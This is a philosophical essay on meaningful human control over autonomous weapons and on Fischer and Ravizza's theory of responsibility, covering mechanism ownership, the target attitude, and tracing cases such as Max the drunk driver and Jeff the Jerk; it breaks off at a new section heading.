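# From Mechanism Ownership to Tracing in Meaningful Human Control

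## Guidance control and meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is a principle from the debate over autonomous weapons. It holds that humans must keep a kind of control over these weapons that leaves humans morally responsible for what the weapons do. Campaigners and diplomats took up the phrase quickly, but for some years nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had developed for individual people in *Responsibility and Control* (1998).

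On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven keep the responsiveness condition in an altered form, but they replace ownership with the requirement that some human who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand it and their own responsibility for it. This requirement is rather different, because ownership is a relation between a person and the workings of her own mind, while a person can understand a weapon she had no part in making. It is therefore an open question whether understanding can serve the same purpose in a theory of responsibility as ownership did.

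### Responsibility and the process behind an action

A person is morally responsible for an action if she stands in the right relation to it for others to hold her to account, typically with praise or blame. Causing something is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If she had no reason to expect the explosion, she may well not be to blame for it.

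Compatibilists think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything anyone does. They therefore need to explain what control people could have in such a world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), the classical answer, from Hobbes and Hume, was that a free person does what she wants and nothing stops her. But someone in the middle of a psychotic hallucination may also do what she wants unimpeded, and she hardly acts of her own free will. Many later compatibilists have therefore examined how an action comes about and whether it comes from a capacity to respond to reasons.

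The same encyclopedia entry has an example that shows what Fischer and Ravizza made of this idea. Frank Zappa is in his studio playing the banjo. If Jimi Hendrix walked in and asked him to play the electric guitar, Frank would gladly put the banjo down. So Frank seems to play freely, because he would stop if he had a good enough reason. Now add Jerry Garcia, in the role of a benevolent demon who wants to hear the banjo. Jerry would rather Frank played of his own accord, but he stands ready to tamper with Frank's mind at the first sign that Frank is about to stop. Frank gives no such sign, and Jerry does nothing. With Jerry there, Frank would go on playing whatever Hendrix said. Yet the playing is still Frank's doing, since Jerry never interfered. (The model is a case from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which the act is a shooting and the question of blame is a good deal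 more pressing.)

*Frank* would not respond to reasons in this situation, so asking whether he would seems to give the wrong verdict. Fischer and Ravizza ask instead about the mechanism, the process that actually led to the action. In the studio, that process is Frank's ordinary practical reasoning. If Jerry were absent and Hendrix made his request, the same reasoning would lead Frank to choose the guitar. The mechanism therefore responds to reasons, even though Frank could not have done anything else with Jerry standing by. Fischer and Ravizza say that Frank has guidance control over his playing, which does not require the power to do otherwise. A person has guidance control over an action when it issues from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.

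Philosophers still dispute this step. Some incompatibilists reply that if Jerry can read Frank's intentions in advance because determinism is true, the example assumes what is in dispute, and that if determinism is false, Frank may have had an alternative. Carolina Sartorio is sympathetic to the general approach but thinks it can do without mechanisms. On her view, the actual causes of Frank's playing include the absence of any request from Hendrix, and those causes are enough to explain why Frank is responsible. Still, the talk of mechanisms matters a great deal for machines, because once we single out a process narrower than the whole person, we can ask whether it really belongs to that person and whether some of it might lie outside their head.

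The word "moderately" in the definition covers several conditions. A mechanism need not recognise every sufficient reason, but the reasons it does recognise must fit together sensibly. If Frank counts Hendrix's request as enough reason to put the banjo down, he should count a fire in the studio as enough too. Some of the reasons must be moral, and the person must be able to act on the reasons she recognises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go out into the street and help someone, at no serious risk to himself, but whose phobia makes this extremely difficult. On their reading of Fischer and Ravizza, potent drugs, brain lesions and coercive threats excuse people on similar grounds.

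Guidance control requires ownership as well as responsiveness because manipulation can leave a person with reasoning that works well but that somebody else installed. Suppose that Jerry, instead of standing by, spent the previous night rebuilding Frank's preferences, and that Frank woke up with a passion for the banjo and priorities to match. His new reasoning would still lead him to put the banjo down for Hendrix and to run from a fire, so it passes a test of responsiveness. Yet many people would hesitate to hold Frank responsible for what comes out of it, because Jerry put it there. A test of responsiveness can catch manipulation that overrides a person's reasoning, but it does not catch this kind.

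Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the mechanism be the agent's own. She makes it her own through a past process they call taking responsibility, in which she comes to see herself as someone whose choices affect the world and who is open to other people's praise and blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a person who knowingly settles an important matter by a coin toss. She has to accept that others will hold her to account for the outcome, and she cannot blame the coin. The coin doesn't respond to reasons and isn't part of anyone's mind, but by knowingly relying on it she has made herself answerable for the result.

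### Where meaningful human control came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to UK policy, which seemed inconsistent. The government had told Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence imagined an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal, provided the system could properly assess the principles of the laws of war.

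Article 36 answered that someone always sets the parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, and that this alone is clearly not sufficient control. It called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, why the system proposed a particular object as a target, and the likely effects. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and execute the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

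The words "over individual attacks" soon dropped out of the phrase. In *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the phrase could already mean control over weapon systems, over the critical functions of autonomous weapons, or over individual attacks. By 2016, when Human Rights Watch and IHRC published *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a memorandum to delegates at the UN talks on conventional weapons, campaigners were defining fully autonomous weapons by the absence of such control. That made the definition of control important, but people who accepted the principle could still disagree about what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one such dispute. Roorda, writing on NATO's targeting procedures, held that commanders who follow them properly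 keep enough control even if no human takes part in the attack itself. Peter Asaro and others insisted that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

Much of the worry was about who would answer for a machine's mistakes. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there is a growing "responsibility gap". Such a gap opens when a system causes harm and no one meets the conditions for being responsible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) summarises his argument, the less people can control or intervene in what a complex computer system does, the less anyone can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

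A responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible for a harm, is easily confused with the less serious problem of many hands, where many people contributed and it is hard to say who should answer for which part. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the analysts who studied the case found it hard to blame any single person. Many of those involved could have acted differently, though, so many of them were probably responsible.

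One remedy is to keep a human "in the loop", so that a person always has some part in the decision, but that person's presence can make very little difference. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a defensive system that could track and target aircraft automatically. Two warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Neither captain disputed the Vincennes's identification, because both thought Aegis gave the cruiser's crew information that they themselves lacked.

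Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give several reasons why a person's presence is not enough for meaningful human control. She may be able to influence one part of a system but not the parts that matter more morally. She may lack information or options, as when her whole task is to press a button whenever a light goes on, an example they take from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. (Article 36 (2015) likewise told British MPs that control must amount to more than pressing a button when a computer indicates.) Someone whose decision strongly affects the outcome may still misjudge what the system can do, or may be in no psychological state to respond well. The law also cannot simply appoint someone to take the blame, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court may find it both unfair and difficult to convict a commander who had none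 of these.

### From one mind to a weapon system

Article 36 listed accountability as one of three requirements, alongside information and action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state the principle a little differently, writing that humans should remain in control of decisions about military force, "and thus morally responsible" for them. The "thus" matters because, if the right kind of control brings responsibility with it, a theory of the control that responsibility requires can also serve as a theory of meaningful human control. Philosophers already had several such theories.

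Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose a compatibilist theory of responsibility largely by elimination. Free will sceptics think nobody is ever morally responsible, so they cannot distinguish weapons that preserve responsibility from weapons that destroy it. Libertarians about free will think responsibility depends on a special human power to act outside the ordinary run of causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that libertarians may have to say that handing any decision to a machine removes human responsibility for it. The older compatibilism of Hobbes and Hume is too weak, since an operator who presses the button on reflex would meet its conditions by causing the attack. The remaining option is recent compatibilism, which requires rational control.

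The argument against the libertarians seems too quick. A libertarian could say that the commander's free choice was to launch, and hold her responsible for what she launched. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not claim to have refuted anyone. They take no side in the general debate, and they call guidance control a promising starting point "whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility". They can therefore alter a part of Fischer and Ravizza's theory without first showing that it was wrong about people, and the alteration then has to be judged by how well it works for machines.

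Fischer and Ravizza were mainly writing about what goes on inside one person, but a drone is outside the people who use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven address this problem with the idea of the extended mind, citing Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) among others. On this view, things outside the body can form part of the process by which a person thinks, decides and acts. If an autonomous weapon is part of the mechanism through which humans carry out a military action, one can apply Fischer and Ravizza's questions to the whole arrangement of people and machinery, and ask whether it responds to reasons and whose it is.

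The proposal takes up only a paragraph and is conditional: *if* we consider such systems part of the mechanism, the theory may apply. Readers who doubt the extended mind will want more argument, and even those who accept it may see a difference between a weapon and sums done on paper. A person who does sums on paper extends her own thinking. A weapon involves programmers, manufacturers, commanders and operators, and it is not obvious that the mechanism extends any one of their minds in particular. This matters a lot for ownership, but it may not matter much for responsiveness, since one can test how a process behaves without knowing who owns it.

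Responsiveness becomes the tracking condition, which requires a system under meaningful human control to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, knowing something requires a true belief that one would hold if it were true and would not hold if it were false. Suppose a military officer relies on a system to tell her whether there are children at a target. Across a wide range of circumstances, the system should report children if and only if they are there. It must also follow her moral reasons, so that its behaviour would change if the facts gave her reason to change the plan. A good record does not prove that a system meets these requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake but turned out to rely on the snow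 in the background of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The relevant reasons must be human, but they may be those of a designer or a legislator rather than the operator. They need not be good reasons either, so a system can serve a commander's bad ends and still be under her control.

Tracking can show that a system responds to human reasons, but not that those reasons belong to the person we propose to blame. Similarly, the flexibility of Frank's new reasoning could not show that the reasoning was his. His case lacked something that had to happen in his past before the mechanism could count as his own.

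## How agents come to own their mechanisms

Frank acquired his passion for the banjo overnight, from Jerry. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people come to own their ordinary reasoning far more slowly, as they grow up and learn to live with others. In *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of their 1998 book that the publisher later put online, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) treat taking responsibility as a necessary part of being morally responsible.

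For Fischer and Ravizza, taking responsibility consists in acquiring certain beliefs about oneself. It does not require an announcement or an offer, unlike the everyday sense in which a minister takes responsibility for a scandal by resigning, or a parent takes responsibility for the school run by offering to drive. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, adds that the person must really have these beliefs and that saying the right things is not enough. Most people presumably go through the whole process without putting it into words.

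### What a child has to learn

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, quotes three conditions from the 1998 book. An agent must see herself as the source of her behaviour, in the sense that her choices and actions have effects in the world. She must accept that she is a fair target of the reactive attitudes because of how she uses this power in certain contexts. And this view of herself must be based on the evidence in an appropriate way. "Reactive attitudes" is Peter Strawson's term for attitudes such as gratitude, resentment and respect towards people we take to be answerable for what they do.

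Agule (2017) argues against any historical condition on responsibility in the dissertation *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*. Agule calls the belief that one's choices have effects the "causal attitude", the acceptance that one is a fair target the "target attitude", and the requirement about evidence the "evidence clause".

Fischer says people typically acquire these beliefs through a gradual moral education. For example, a two-year-old girl pushes over her brother's tower of blocks, and he howls. The next day she does it again, and he howls again. On the third day she leaves the tower alone, and nobody howls. She is learning that her choices affect what happens around her, which is the causal attitude in its simplest form.

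Her parents scold her about the tower and praise her when she helps to rebuild it. At first, the scolding may be just another noise to her after the crash, and her parents may be training her as much as blaming her. A few years later she protests that it was an accident, or that he started it. Such an excuse is a good sign that she has the target attitude, because a child who pleads that *this* push was an accident has accepted that she could fairly be blamed for a deliberate one. According to Agule, Fischer and Ravizza would lead us to expect someone with the target attitude to respond to blame with a justification, an excuse or guilt, while someone without it might ignore the blame or find it baffling.

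The words "in certain contexts" allow for her excuses. She can accept blame for pushing but refuse it for sneezing and still be taking responsibility. Learning which excuses other people accept is probably a large part of learning to be a fair target.

By this time, she has often seen towers fall when she pushed them and stand when she did not, and people have been cross or pleased with her accordingly. If her beliefs about herself rest on this experience, she also meets the evidence clause. Fischer holds that someone who completes this process makes certain mechanisms of action their own.

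The evidence clause deals with people who have the right beliefs from the wrong source. If Jerry had been more thorough, he might have made Frank firmly believe that he was answerable for his new enthusiasm. Frank would then have seen himself much as the girl sees herself, but because of Jerry's tampering rather than anything in his own experience.

A lot depends on what "appropriate" means, and Fischer repeats the word in 2006 without defining it. The standard cannot be very demanding if ordinary children are to meet it. The girl has never weighed the evidence for her own agency and could not say what that evidence is. Perhaps it is enough that her experience sustains her belief in her own agency, so that she would start to doubt it if pushing towers stopped having any effect.

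The target attitude is harder to fit to this pattern. The girl can observe that people blame her, but it is less clear that she can observe that they are *right* to. She can learn how the practice works, including that it applies to her brother too and that people relent when she could not help what she did. The dispute with sceptics about responsibility is more or less about whether these facts are evidence that the blame is fair.

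### Owning a kind of mechanism

The girl does not have to repeat the process each time she acts. She takes responsibility for acting from a certain *kind* of mechanism, in this case her ordinary practical reasoning, so later actions that come from the same kind of mechanism count as coming from a mechanism of her own.

Suppose she grows up to be an accountant and, after some thought, moves a client's money into her own account. She has never asked herself whether she would be a fair target of blame for this transfer, and she may be avoiding the question. She is still a fair target, because she made this kind of reasoning her own years ago. If people had to take responsibility for each action separately, the accountant could escape blame by refusing to think about the transfer, and shameless people would be responsible for very little of what they did.

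Ownership of one kind of mechanism does not carry over to another. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, distinguish ordinary practical reasoning from reasoning to which someone has added crucial inputs by direct manipulation. On their view, a person who wakes up with manipulated reasoning does not yet own it, though she might take responsibility for it later.

The philosopher Michael Bratman pressed Fischer and Ravizza on how to tell whether two pieces of reasoning belong to the same kind, and they admitted that they had no worked-out theory. They sort mechanisms in what seem to be natural ways, try to be consistent, and ask the reader to check whether they have succeeded. Fischer also warns against reading too much into the word "mechanism", by which he means little more than "way".

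This is a fairly serious gap, because how we sort mechanisms into kinds determines how much an agent owns. If the kind is as broad as "whatever goes on in her head", the accountant owns anything a manipulator puts there. She owns hardly any reasoning she has not already done if the kind is as narrow as "reasoning about client accounts late on a Friday". The natural sorting is somewhere in between and produces the right result in the embezzlement case, but it is less helpful with a temper that first appears in middle age, or with a phobia.

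Fischer and Ravizza discuss a case of phobia described by Alfred Mele, one of their most persistent critics. Agoraphobia has kept a man called Fred indoors for ten years. He even missed his daughter's wedding, despite his family's pleas and offers of incentives. Yet he would run out of the house if it caught fire, because raging fires frighten him more than the street does. Fischer and Ravizza count Fred as responsible for staying at home, though they would not be inclined to blame him for it. They suggest that the mechanism is his because we can assume that the phobia developed in him in a certain way, unlike a desire implanted by a scientist. They do not mention any moment at which Fred came to see himself as answerable for what he does out of fear.

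People can also own a mechanism without knowing how it works. Fischer and Ravizza say that their way of sorting mechanisms does not require the agent to know everything about a mechanism's inner workings or the causes of its inputs. The girl can therefore own her mechanism even though she knows nothing about her brain and little about why she wanted to push the tower over. The evidence clause concerns her beliefs about herself as an agent, which could be sound even if her views on how minds work were entirely wrong.

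### Three jobs for one condition

In the theory, ownership excludes mechanisms that other people have put in place, requires the agent to see herself in a certain way, and makes her responsibility depend on her past. These three functions are separate, which is easy to miss because a normal upbringing provides everything needed for all of them.

Frank's case called for a way to exclude mechanisms that are not the agent's own. Fischer mentions *The Manchurian Candidate*, in which captors brainwash a soldier into becoming an assassin, and says that someone under such secret mind control is not using his own practical reasoning.

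Fischer calls the account "subjective" because of its requirement about how agents see themselves. Suppose two people reason equally well and nobody has manipulated their minds. One thinks that other people can fairly resent her for what she does, while the other sincerely thinks that nobody can fairly resent her. On the 1998 version of the theory, only the first owns her mechanism.

Fischer and Ravizza wrote in their book that *taking* responsibility is a historical notion. Bratman pointed out the slip, and in their reply they said instead that *moral* responsibility is the historical notion, because being responsible now requires an earlier process of taking responsibility. Two people who are exactly alike today could therefore differ in responsibility because of what happened to them before.

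A theory could use ownership for any one of these purposes without the others. It could exclude installed mechanisms directly, with a rule that people are not responsible for acting on values they acquired in a way that bypassed their capacity to assess them. Mele has proposed a similar condition. Such a rule would not depend on how the agent sees herself. Fred's case suggests that Fischer and Ravizza sometimes think this way too, since the phobia seems to be his because nobody gave it to him.

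A theory could also require the self-view and ignore the past. Agule points out that having an attitude requires no more history than having an intention, so both the causal attitude and the target attitude could be part of an agent's state when she acts. On his reading, the evidence clause adds the historical requirement, because it concerns how she arrived at those attitudes. If he is right, the clause matters more than its wording suggests, because it connects the self-view to the past and prevents a manipulator from getting around the exclusion by installing the self-view along with everything else.

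### Whether responsible people must think they are responsible

Critics have mostly attacked the self-view requirement. Andrew Eshleman objected in 2001 that whether someone is responsible for an action does not depend on whether they believe they are. A man who owes his sister a thousand pounds owes it even if he has convinced himself that it was a gift, and we might expect responsibility to work in the same way. Otherwise, a landlord so arrogant that he thinks nobody is entitled to judge him would not be responsible for evicting his tenants.

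Fischer and Ravizza could say that the landlord does have the target attitude, because he takes credit for his buildings and expects gratitude, which is a reactive attitude, when he mends a boiler. They also have a more direct answer in their reply to Mele, which quotes Galen Strawson's view that we are free, if we are, "partly because we see ourselves and our action in a certain way". Some facts about people depend on how they see themselves. For example, it is hard to make a promise without any idea that one is promising. If responsibility is more like promising than like debt, Eshleman's objection fails. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they hardly know how to argue that it is, but they offer two cases to make the idea attractive.

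Fischer and Ravizza describe an addict who sees that his urge to take a drug is irresistible and gives in because he knows that resisting is futile. They also describe a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken. Neither man is to blame for his predicament, and each becomes passive, the addict about taking the drug and the sailor about where his boat goes. Fischer and Ravizza say that both lack "self-engagement", which they find difficult to define but which concerns how an agent sees his own behaviour. They hold that the reactive attitudes are responses to behaviour with this quality and are inappropriate without it.

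These examples can't show whether an agent's view of himself matters, because both men lack control anyway. The addict's urge is irresistible and the sailor's rudder is broken, so we would excuse them whatever they thought about it. We need a case in which the agent's view of himself is false.

Suppose the rudder is sound but the sailor has good reason to think it has snapped. He lets the boat drift and it hits a dinghy. Most of us would excuse him, at least if he could not easily have checked, and this gives some support to treating the causal attitude as a condition of responsibility. But the excuse seems to be ordinary ignorance about one particular thing at one time. Agule remarks that all of us are regularly in the sailor's position in some part of our lives, whereas a person who lacked the causal attitude altogether would scarcely be an agent. He is prepared to accept the causal attitude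 as a condition of responsibility, so the main dispute is about the target attitude.

Mele's best-known character in this debate, Phil, is a philosopher who comes back from a stay in London a hard determinist, someone who thinks that determinism is true and that nobody is ever responsible for anything. Phil now regards moral responsibility as a very useful myth. He still reasons as well as before, knows that his choices have effects, and cares about other people's well-being as well as his own and acts on that concern. He has only stopped believing that anyone, himself included, could be a fair target of resentment or gratitude.

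In their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza accepted that such a person is not responsible for what he does. Mele thinks their theory reverses the correct verdicts, because it holds Fred responsible for staying indoors and Phil responsible for nothing. Mele's objection is easy to sympathise with. If Phil breaks a promise to a colleague and then tells her that determinism is true, she is unlikely to accept that as an excuse.

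Fischer and Ravizza begin their defence by doubting whether Phil still has reactive attitudes of his own. They do not see how someone can genuinely respect a person while sincerely believing that respect is, all things considered, unjustified. On their view, Phil can say and do the usual things, but without the attitudes behind them. This may well be true, but it bears on whether Phil can hold *other* people responsible, while Mele's question is whether they can hold Phil responsible. Fischer and Ravizza recognise this and compare Phil with the addict and the sailor. They argue that he too lacks self-engagement, though for a different reason, because he does not see his behaviour as an exercise of freedom. They add that he may still be an appropriate target for sanctions, incentives and attitudes similar to resentment.

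The comparison does not seem strong enough to support their argument. The addict is passive because he has given up trying. Phil has given up only a belief about what people deserve, and he deliberates and acts as he always did. Fischer later drew the same distinction in his 2006 reply, noting that the addict and the sailor lack the causal attitude, whereas Phil lacks only the target attitude. He adds that this may be why Phil is responsible and they are not.

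Michael McKenna has suggested that Fischer and Ravizza could avoid the problem more easily by judging whether someone has the target attitude from what he does rather than from the theories he professes. If Phil apologises when he is late and bristles when someone accuses him unfairly, perhaps he sees himself as a fair target whatever he says in seminars. This would solve the problem for most real sceptics, but it would also make the target attitude a very weak condition, because almost anyone who gets along with other people would satisfy it. Nor does it help with Phil as Mele describes him, if we suppose that his new conviction also changes how he acts and reacts.

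The verdict on Phil may also depend on what responsibility is. Fischer and Ravizza work with Strawson's idea that to be responsible is to be an apt target of the reactive attitudes, but they are not certain that it is correct. They mention an alternative, the "ledger" view, on which a responsible person is an apt target of judgements of right and wrong. This view makes it easier to imagine that beings with no emotions could be responsible, a possibility Mele had raised. Fischer and Ravizza say that the ledger view would still require a self-view, but the agent would have to see herself as an apt target of moral judgements instead of reactive attitudes. Phil might meet this requirement, because he could think that he acted wrongly in breaking his promise and still deny that anybody should resent him for it.

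Agule suspects that the target attitude gets its appeal from a confusion. He grants that blame works normally only when the person blamed takes it in. But blame has uses other than communicating with the wrongdoer, and what someone did can warrant it even when it will achieve nothing. His main objection is that whether we should *express* blame is a separate question from whether the person is responsible. Reproaching Phil may be pointless, but it is often pointless to reproach people who are plainly responsible.

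His co-supervisor David Brink suggested a more modest role for the target attitude, as something people may need in order to become responsive to reasons at all. This seems plausible for the girl with the blocks. A child who never took scolding to be about *her* might never learn to notice the reasons the scolding was meant to teach. The target attitude would then help explain how people become responsible, but it wouldn't be a condition of being responsible. An adult who later lost it, as Phil did, could stay responsible.

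In 2005, Neal Judisch described an agent who thinks of himself as responsible, and who appears to be responsible, but who fails to take responsibility in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. This agent is awkward for their account because he has the belief that Phil lacks but still falls short, since they also require him to have acquired it in the right way. One can imagine a man whose only reason for believing that others may fairly blame him is that a fortune-teller told him so. He keeps his promises, apologises when he breaks them, and reasons as well as his neighbours. If he robbed one of them, it would be strange to excuse him because his belief came from a fortune-teller.

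Fischer and Ravizza might answer that the basis of a belief can change. The man has spent years among people who praise and blame him, and this experience may now sustain his belief, even if the fortune-teller started it. They do allow that a person can later take responsibility for a mechanism she did not own at first. But this answer only covers people whose beliefs have changed in this way. Someone who still believed it purely on the fortune-teller's word would remain a counterexample, since he seems no less responsible than the rest of us.

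Judisch also found a tension between the verdict on people like Phil and Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility for consequences. Roughly, when Phil reasoned his way into scepticism, he used a mechanism that was still his own. If people can be responsible for what results from using such a mechanism, Phil could be responsible for becoming a sceptic, and perhaps for some of what he did afterwards. It would then be odd to say that his scepticism had ended his responsibility.

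Fischer has since considered weakening his account. In his 2006 reply, he says he is not confident about Phil but is willing to consider dropping the target attitude while keeping the causal attitude and the evidence clause. Phil would then count as responsible. Fischer thinks this change would also answer Eshleman, and it would apparently resolve the fortune-teller case, since nobody would need a well-founded belief about blame any more. He concedes that the remaining conditions would not capture what people ordinarily mean by taking responsibility, and he is content to use the phrase as a technical term. In 2010 he went a little further and said that, if necessary, he could drop the subjective element and still hold that responsibility is historical.

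These are offers rather than retractions, and the one from 2006 has a drawback. If ownership requires only the causal attitude and the evidence for it, the girl owned her practical reasoning at about the age of two, when she found out that towers fall if she pushes them and before she had learned anything about blame. We would still not hold her responsible at that age, but we would have to explain this by the other half of guidance control, because she could not yet recognise moral reasons or act on them.

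## Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice

A very drunk adult may be no better than a two-year-old at responding to moral reasons, but hardly anybody excuses him. Fischer and Ravizza discuss a driver called Max, who drinks until he is "almost oblivious to his surroundings", starts driving home and kills a child at a crosswalk. By assumption, he is too drunk to respond to reasons both when he decides to drive and when he hits the child. He therefore lacks guidance control at both times, and if responsibility always required control at the time of the act, he would not be to blame.

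Fischer and Ravizza hold Max responsible because he had control when he was drinking. Philosophers call this *tracing* because it traces his responsibility back to that earlier time. They call the resulting responsibility *derivative*, and contrast it with the *direct* responsibility people have for what they do with control and awareness at the time.

### What the principle requires

*Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (Agule 2016) quotes the one sentence in the 1998 book that states the tracing principle. Under this principle, a person who acts from an unresponsive mechanism at time T2 can be responsible for what she does then if two conditions were met at an earlier time, T1. She must have acted from a reasons-responsive mechanism at T1, and it must have been reasonable to expect her to know that acting this way would, or might, lead her to act from an unresponsive mechanism at T2.

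The principle sets no conditions on Max at T2, when he may be unable to see a reason to stop or to act on one. At T1, he doesn't have to intend the later act, or even think about it, as long as we could fairly expect him to know of the risk. A man who never thinks about the journey home is no less responsible than one who worries about it and orders another drink.

It is less clear how much Max must foresee. Taken literally, the principle requires him to know only that drinking might leave him unresponsive to reasons, not what he might do in that state. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) set a stricter requirement. In their example, Dan gets drunk at a surprise party and runs over a pedestrian on the way home. For Dan to be responsible, they say, he must have known that getting drunk might well lead to his driving drunk and hitting someone. They think drunk drivers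 easily meet this standard, because everyone knows, or should know, what alcohol does to driving. Agule points out that a person can foresee being unfit to drive without foreseeing that he will try to. This objection might apply to someone who came to the party by train and drove home in a borrowed car, but not to someone who had parked outside.

Foresight separates Max from people who become incapacitated through no fault of their own. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, imagines a driver whose iced tea someone has secretly spiked. He drank the tea as freely as Max drank his alcohol, but he had no reason to expect the result, so we do not blame him. The Minnesota Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1976 about a hit-and-run driver who said his prescription medicine had incapacitated him. According to Agule, the court was willing to excuse him if the medicine had made him temporarily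 insane and he neither knew nor had good reason to know that it would.

Agule notes, following Douglas Husak, that alcohol often impairs people's reasoning but rarely destroys it, so most real drunk drivers, unlike Max, are still partly responsive to reasons and, to that extent, directly responsible. Our confidence that Max is to blame may come partly from our experience of drivers who were much less impaired than he was.

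### How tracing differs from ownership

Tracing makes some people responsible even though they lack control when they act, whereas the ownership condition rules out responsibility for some people whose mechanisms respond well to reasons. We can suppose that Max came to own his practical reasoning as most people do while growing up, and that no one has tampered with it. He does not respond to reasons when he drives drunk, so to decide whether to blame him we need to know how he got drunk, and knowing whether he owns his mechanism would not help. For this reason, Agule sets the ownership condition aside in a note, saying that it has no bearing on tracing.

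Frank is the opposite case. He is responsive, so no earlier choice is needed to make up for a lack of responsiveness. He also made no such choice, because he was asleep when Jerry installed the passion for the banjo in him. Tracing therefore does not apply to Frank, and only the ownership condition can excuse him.

Tracing relies on ownership at one point. Fischer and Tognazzini say a trace must lead back to something the agent did freely. On the account they adopt, acting freely means acting with guidance control, which includes ownership. Suppose Jerry had given Frank a passion for whisky instead, and Frank had got drunk the next evening and crashed his car. We could trace the crash to the drinking, but the drinking came from reasoning that Frank did not own, so the trace would not make him responsible.

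Both conditions also make responsibility depend on the past. Timpe's *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* quotes Fischer and Ravizza as writing that the tracing part of their theory makes it "genuinely historical". A theory that dropped ownership but kept tracing would therefore still be historical. However, a person's past would matter only if they lacked control at the time of acting, so Frank's past would not matter.

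Libertarians also use tracing. When Martin Luther refused to recant, he claimed that he could do no other. Robert Kane, for example, would hold Luther responsible even if that was true, provided that Luther had made himself that kind of man through earlier choices and could have made some of them differently. This trace is much longer than Max's because it goes back through years of character-forming choices. People can seldom tell what such choices will lead to.

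### Jeff the Jerk

*The Trouble with Tracing* (Vargas 2005) argues that tracing is a problem for many theories of responsibility. These theories accept a knowledge condition: an agent is responsible for an outcome only if he could reasonably have foreseen it at some suitable earlier time. But many of the cases that seem to call for tracing also seem to violate this condition.

His best-known example, which Fischer and Tognazzini reproduce at length, is Jeff the Jerk. Jeff is a middle manager whose superiors tell him to lay off a group of long-standing employees, and he does it rudely and inconsiderately. At 15, he noticed that the boys who did well with girls were jerks, and after some hesitation he set out to become like them. His parents put his rudeness down to his age and ignored it, the girls paid him attention, and within a school year he was a jerk.

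Vargas thinks that Jeff is responsible for how he fires people, even though his character now puts this beyond his control. We therefore have to trace his responsibility to an earlier choice, and the obvious one is his decision at 15. But no 15-year-old worrying about girls could reasonably foresee that he would one day lay off employees in a despicable way. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine the knowledge condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

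Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff lacks control. A habit can respond to reasons even when the person does not stop to think, and we normally assume that jerks could behave better if they tried. But they grant for the sake of argument that he does lack control, and ask how specifically Jeff had to foresee what he would do. He could not have foreseen firing those people on that day in that manner. It would also be too much to expect him to foresee firing anyone. But he could have foreseen treating some people badly at some time because of his jerky character, and Fischer and Tognazzini think this is enough. Similarly, people who choose to get drunk are accountable for what they do afterwards, although they cannot know it beforehand "in all its florid particularity".

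Vargas anticipated this reply and suggested that the young Jeff might have thought of his new manner as cool rather than jerky. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that Jeff should still have expected it to involve treating people badly, whatever he called it.

A more worrying objection is that general descriptions make people responsible for too much, since everyone can foresee offending somebody at some point. Fischer and Tognazzini accept that we may be responsible for offending people inadvertently, but they say we may not be *blameworthy* for it. They leave open what a person must foresee to be blameworthy, which is quite a large gap because we wanted tracing to explain why Max is to blame.

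Another of Vargas's characters, Ruben, comes home from a football game after a few beers and throws his four-year-old niece in the air, as he always does. This time he throws her a little too enthusiastically and fails to catch her, and she breaks her leg. Vargas says that Ruben could not have foreseen how the beer, his team's victory and the child's wriggling would combine. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that he could have foreseen that he *might* drop her. They add that a bare possibility is not enough, but they do not work out how likely the outcome must be.

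### Greg the Greedy

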